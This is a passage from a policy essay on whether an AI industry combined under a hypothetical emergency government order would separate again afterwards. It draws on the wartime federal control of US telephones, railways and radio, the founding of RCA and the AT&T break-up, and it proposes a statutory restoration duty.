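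A pardon would not protect a competitor from a civil lawsuit. Congress could let the original developer sue any company that received its weights, and could provide for an automatic ban on using those weights or any model derived from them. It would have to exclude such transfers from section 707 of the DPA, which might otherwise protect the recipient for complying with an invalid order. The recipient's lawyers would then have good reason to advise against accepting the weights, even if the programme office offered them for free.

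## Whether a divided industry separates again after the emergency

Even if the example order expires on time and every company gets its property back, the AI industry might end up less divided than before. Companies that have worked under one office may want to merge, and the officials who ran them together may encourage it. During the First World War the United States took over its telephones, telegraphs, railways and radio stations, and returned them all by March 1920. But the telephone industry became more concentrated afterwards, and long-distance radio passed to a near-monopoly that the navy had helped to create.

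### Telephones and telegraphs

By 1913 AT&T, the largest American telephone company, controlled Western Union, the largest telegraph company, and was buying up competing independent telephone companies. That December it settled an antitrust case by promising to sell its stake in Western Union, stop buying direct competitors and connect the independents to its long-distance lines. This promise became known as the Kingsbury Commitment, after the AT&T vice president who negotiated it.

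Historians disagree about how much AT&T's promise achieved. A history published by the FCC, the US communications regulator, calls it "a wolf in sheep's clothing" because it gave AT&T's strategy official approval. Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, think it worked for a few years, and the figures support this view. AT&T bought about 136,000 telephone lines in 1912, but an average of about 27,000 a year from 1913 to 1916. The independents still had 45 per cent of the market when AT&T made the promise.

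The independents then began to want to sell. In 1917 the Justice Department agreed to let AT&T buy a competitor if AT&T gave up as many lines elsewhere, and AT&T's purchases that year rose to about 132,000 lines. Because the commitment was only a settlement, the department could relax it without a vote of Congress.

In July 1918 Congress let the president take over the country's telegraph and telephone lines until it had ratified a peace treaty. Woodrow Wilson had assured Congress that he would use the power only if telegraph workers went on strike. He used it six days after signing the law, although there was no strike. He put the lines under Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, who had long wanted the government to own them.

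Burleson left the companies' managers in place. In December he handed operations to a board with two members from AT&T, one from Western Union and one from the independents. That board now ran the two companies that the 1913 settlement had separated, without anyone buying shares. A week after the armistice, Burleson had ordered the telegraph companies to operate as one system. When the Commercial Cable Company refused to combine its undersea cables with Western Union's, he removed its officers and directors from control. He told competing telephone companies to plan mergers, and approved 34.

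AT&T benefited from the arrangement. The government guaranteed its usual dividend and took on the risk of running the network. Burleson raised long-distance rates by 20 per cent and approved other increases, worth about $50 million in all. Ten states won injunctions against some of the increases, but the Supreme Court sided with Burleson in June 1919. By then consumers, state regulators, unions and the companies all wanted government control to end. In late June Congress passed a law to end it, and the companies regained control of their wires at midnight on 31 July.

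Burleson therefore returned the wires within the legal time limit, but the limit had little effect on when he returned them. The Senate never approved the Treaty of Versailles, and the president did not proclaim a separate treaty with Germany until November 1921. If Burleson's management had been popular, he could lawfully have kept the wires for two more years.

In 1921 the Willis-Graham Act let telephone companies merge with the approval of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and telephones. The commission approved 271 of the 274 acquisitions it considered up to 1934, according to the website History of Computer Communications. By that year AT&T had about 80 per cent of the market.

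The takeover probably sped up a move toward monopoly that had already begun. Janson and Yoo argue that the takeover was an important and neglected cause of this monopoly. Burleson did want mergers, and in 1919 he recommended a law much like the Willis-Graham Act, which Congress passed two years later. But AT&T's purchases had already jumped in 1917, before the takeover, and in 1918 it sold more lines than it bought. The independents themselves asked for the act because some of them feared bankruptcy.

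AT&T never bought Western Union back, so the separation between telephones and telegraphs survived both the takeover and the 1921 act, but competition among telephone companies did not. This is mildly encouraging for reformers, whose rule would separate different levels of the AI industry. It offers less hope that the three competing developers in the example order would stay separate, because a rule against owning firms at other levels would not stop them from merging.

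### Railways

Wilson took over the railways at the end of December 1917, when they were nearly overwhelmed by traffic to the Atlantic ports. Congress set the terms three months later in the Federal Control Act. The government could guarantee each railway its average operating income from the three years before July 1917, and had to return the property in about the same condition. Control could last at most 21 months after the president proclaimed the ratification of a peace treaty.

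Two other sections were meant to keep the emergency from changing the industry permanently. Under one, antitrust cases against the railways would continue as if the government had not taken control, although a court could delay enforcing its judgment at the government's request. The other called the act "emergency legislation" and stated that it did not prejudge future policy on who should own or control the railways.

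Running the railways together had benefits. Financial History (2024) reports that the government reassigned 850,000 freight cars and pooled equipment, turning a shortage of 148,000 cars in November 1917 into a small surplus a year later. But the government also raised rates by 28 per cent and ran a large deficit.

Unlike the telephone companies, the railways were in no hurry to leave federal control, because the government had allowed them higher rates than the ICC had. The unions, which had won pay rises, also liked federal control. Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* recounts that William McAdoo, who ran the system, wanted to extend federal control by five years. Businesses that shipped goods by rail objected to the higher rates and had allies in the House. Wilson returned the railways to their owners on 1 March 1920, as he had announced in December 1919.

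The National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* explains that Congress had to change the conditions for returning the railways because the Senate had not ratified a treaty. The 1918 act also let the president return them whenever he chose, so Wilson could have acted without Congress. If neither had acted, federal control could lawfully have continued until August 1923.

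Congress used the return to change its policy on competition. The *Transportation Act of 1920* required the ICC to plan the merger of the country's railways into "a limited number of systems", while preserving as much competition as possible. It exempted approved mergers from the antitrust laws and let competing railways share traffic and earnings if the commission agreed. The president also kept the power to take over the railways in another war.

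At least one wartime merger outlived federal control. In 1918, with the government's encouragement, the main companies that carried parcels by rail combined into the American Railway Express Company. The 1920 act gave the company 30 days to apply to the ICC for permanent approval, and barred anyone from dissolving it while the ICC decided. The ICC approved the merger.

The larger plan mostly failed. The commission did not publish a final version until 1929, and no railway had to merge unless it agreed to. Most of the big railways were still separate companies ten years after the return to private control, and Congress dropped the plan in 1940. A government that favours consolidation may therefore achieve little if the companies can refuse.

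### Radio

Before the war, patents divided the radio industry. The American Marconi company, AT&T, General Electric (GE) and the inventor Edwin Armstrong each held rights to important parts of a modern radio, so none of them could lawfully build the best equipment alone. A 1912 law let the president close or take over radio stations in wartime, and Wilson did so in April 1917. The navy ran more than fifty commercial stations as part of its own network and closed the others. It also promised to protect manufacturers from patent claims, which let them use one another's inventions.

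The navy did not want to give radio back. It supported a bill, introduced ten days after the armistice in November 1918, that would have given it permanent control. The navy had also been buying radio companies, which angered the committee considering the bill. The committee shelved the bill, and Congress forbade further purchases. The navy returned the stations on 1 March 1920.

By then naval officers had helped set up a private company that would dominate long-distance radio. Howeth (1963), in *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*, describes how British Marconi tried to buy 24 powerful transmitters from GE, along with exclusive rights to the technology. In April 1919 two officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, persuaded GE's directors not to sell. That left GE without a large customer for an expensive invention, so the officers and the company discussed creating an American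 radio company to use it.

A draft agreement would have committed the navy to ask Congress to give this company a monopoly. Josephus Daniels, the navy secretary, would not sign it without consulting the Cabinet and Congress. GE founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) that October without the agreement, and RCA took over American Marconi's stations, patents and staff. RCA's charter limited foreign shareholdings to 20 per cent and allowed the government to take part in the company's affairs. Bullard attended nearly all of its early board meetings.

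RCA and GE agreed to use each other's patents, which Howeth says gave RCA "a virtual U.S. monopoly" in long-distance radio. AT&T joined the patent-sharing in 1920. In 1926 RCA bought AT&T's radio stations and formed the National Broadcasting Company, according to the Science Museum Group's *Radio Corporation of America*. In 1930 the government sued to break up the arrangement, and GE gave up its RCA shares in a settlement two years later.

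The patent deals also had benefits, since they let companies make complete radios. And if the navy had done nothing, British Marconi might have had the monopoly instead. But radio is the most worrying of the three wartime cases for AI, because a limit on emergency orders would not have covered anything the navy's officers did to help combine the industry. The navy obeyed Congress and gave back every station it had to, but its officers still persuaded one private company to take the lead.

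### The break-up of AT&T

AT&T's later history is the best evidence that an industry can prepare for emergencies while staying divided. In November 1974 the Justice Department sued to make the company give up its equipment maker, Western Electric, and some or all of its local telephone companies. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to break itself up and did so on 1 January 1984, as American Heritage's *Breaking the Connection* recounts. AT&T kept Western Electric and the long-distance business, while seven new regional companies took over local service.

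In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop its suit to break up AT&T, because the armed forces relied on the company's network and a single manager could restore it fastest after an attack. William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, refused.

The government dealt with the security problem separately. The court's decree required the regional companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. In September 1982 Ronald Reagan created a committee of company executives to advise the president on emergency communications. In January 1984, the month of the break-up, the government and the companies opened a joint coordinating centre, where representatives of competing firms could agree on which damaged lines to repair first. The centre helped coordinate repairs after the attacks of September 2001.

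Competition grew in the meantime, and AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to about 55 per cent in 1994. Harold Greene, the federal judge who had approved the decree, supervised it until Congress replaced it in 1996. The regional companies then began to merge, and in 2005 one of them, SBC, bought AT&T. The separation lasted while a judge enforced it, and much of it disappeared within ten years of the decree's end.

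This case weakens the argument that firms must come under one command before they can respond to a crisis together. The telephone companies could agree on repairs without giving one another their most valuable technology, and AI companies could do much the same in many emergencies, such as a cyberattack on several data centres. But the case does not show that an industry would separate again after an emergency takeover, because there was no takeover. The network also never faced the nuclear attack the Defense Department feared.

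### How AI differs

The wartime governments gave the industries back before the law required it, partly because telephone users and shippers saw their bills go up under federal control and complained to Congress. An AI programme would probably pay the companies from public funds, so most voters would notice no change. The chip maker's displaced customers would object, but there are far fewer of them than there were telephone users.

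A year of government control would also change the AI industry more than it changed the telephone industry. A telephone company that got its wires back in 1919 could serve the same customers with the same equipment. A developer that had spent the year working for the programme office might return to the market with an outdated model and no customers. It might then ask to merge with a stronger competitor, as the independent telephone companies did, and Congress would find it hard to refuse a company about to fail.

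The programme office would also need experts. Burleson had nobody who could run a telephone network, so he relied on AT&T's executives and came to trust its president, Theodore Vail, as an adviser. An office that relied on the leading developer's engineers might similarly come to share that company's view of how to organise the industry.

The Justice Department relaxed the Kingsbury Commitment by itself. The example order assumes a separation rule passed by Congress, which the department could not relax alone, and this difference favours the reformers. But Congress could still repeal the rule after the emergency, and it made mergers easier in both 1920 and 1921.

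### A restoration duty

An expiry date ends an order but does not undo agreements the companies made while it was in force. Congress could add a restoration duty, which would require the government and the companies to restore the separation by a set date. None of the wartime laws contained such a duty. The 1918 railway act came closest, but it protected the companies' property and income more than competition among them.

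| Part of the duty | What the statute would require | The experience behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | On the day of the order, an official records each company's owners, major contracts, licences and access to other companies' models | The 1918 act used the railways' earlier income and the condition of their property as a standard |
| Date | Separation is complete 90 days after the order ends, and by a fixed calendar date in any case | The wartime limits depended on a peace treaty that took three years |
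| Unwinding | Mergers, joint ventures and exclusive licences made under the order end on that date unless they pass ordinary antitrust review | The wartime express company became permanent |
| Merger freeze | The companies covered by the order may not buy one another for three years | Telephone companies could merge freely from 1921 |
| End of payments | Guaranteed income under the order stops on the restoration date | The railways were in no hurry to leave federal control |
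| Enforcer | A named federal court can order the companies to separate | Greene supervised the AT&T decree for 12 years |

Who can enforce the duty matters most. If only the Justice Department could, a president who liked the combined industry could tell the department not to act. A court is more independent, but someone has to bring it a case. As with lawsuits against the order itself, Congress could let the chip maker's displaced customers and developers left out of the programme sue.

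A merger freeze could leave a failing developer with no buyer. The statute could allow a sale to a company outside the programme that did not operate at another level of the industry. If no such buyer existed, the government could lend the developer money for a limited time, which would be cheaper than trying to break up a merged company later.

Restoration would also mean ending the programme's contracts and deleting copied weights. Deciding what to do with a model the developers trained together is much harder, because it never belonged to any one of them and nobody can divide it into three parts.

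Congress could require the programme office to delete the joint model, which would do the most for competition. The Pentagon would probably object if the model was better than anything else it had. Congress could instead give each of the three developers a copy, but they would then have much the same product, and every other developer would be further behind. The patent-sharing around RCA similarly helped its members and made it harder for others to compete. The government could also keep the model for a short list of public uses and give no company access. That would preserve the model's value in a later emergency, though the government would need its own staff to run it.

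Congress should make this choice before any emergency, while nobody has a valuable joint model to defend. A later Congress could still change the law, as it did for telephones two years after the government returned the wires to private control. But if there had been a three-year freeze, companies that wanted to merge in those first two years would have had to persuade Congress to repeal an explicit promise to restore competition.
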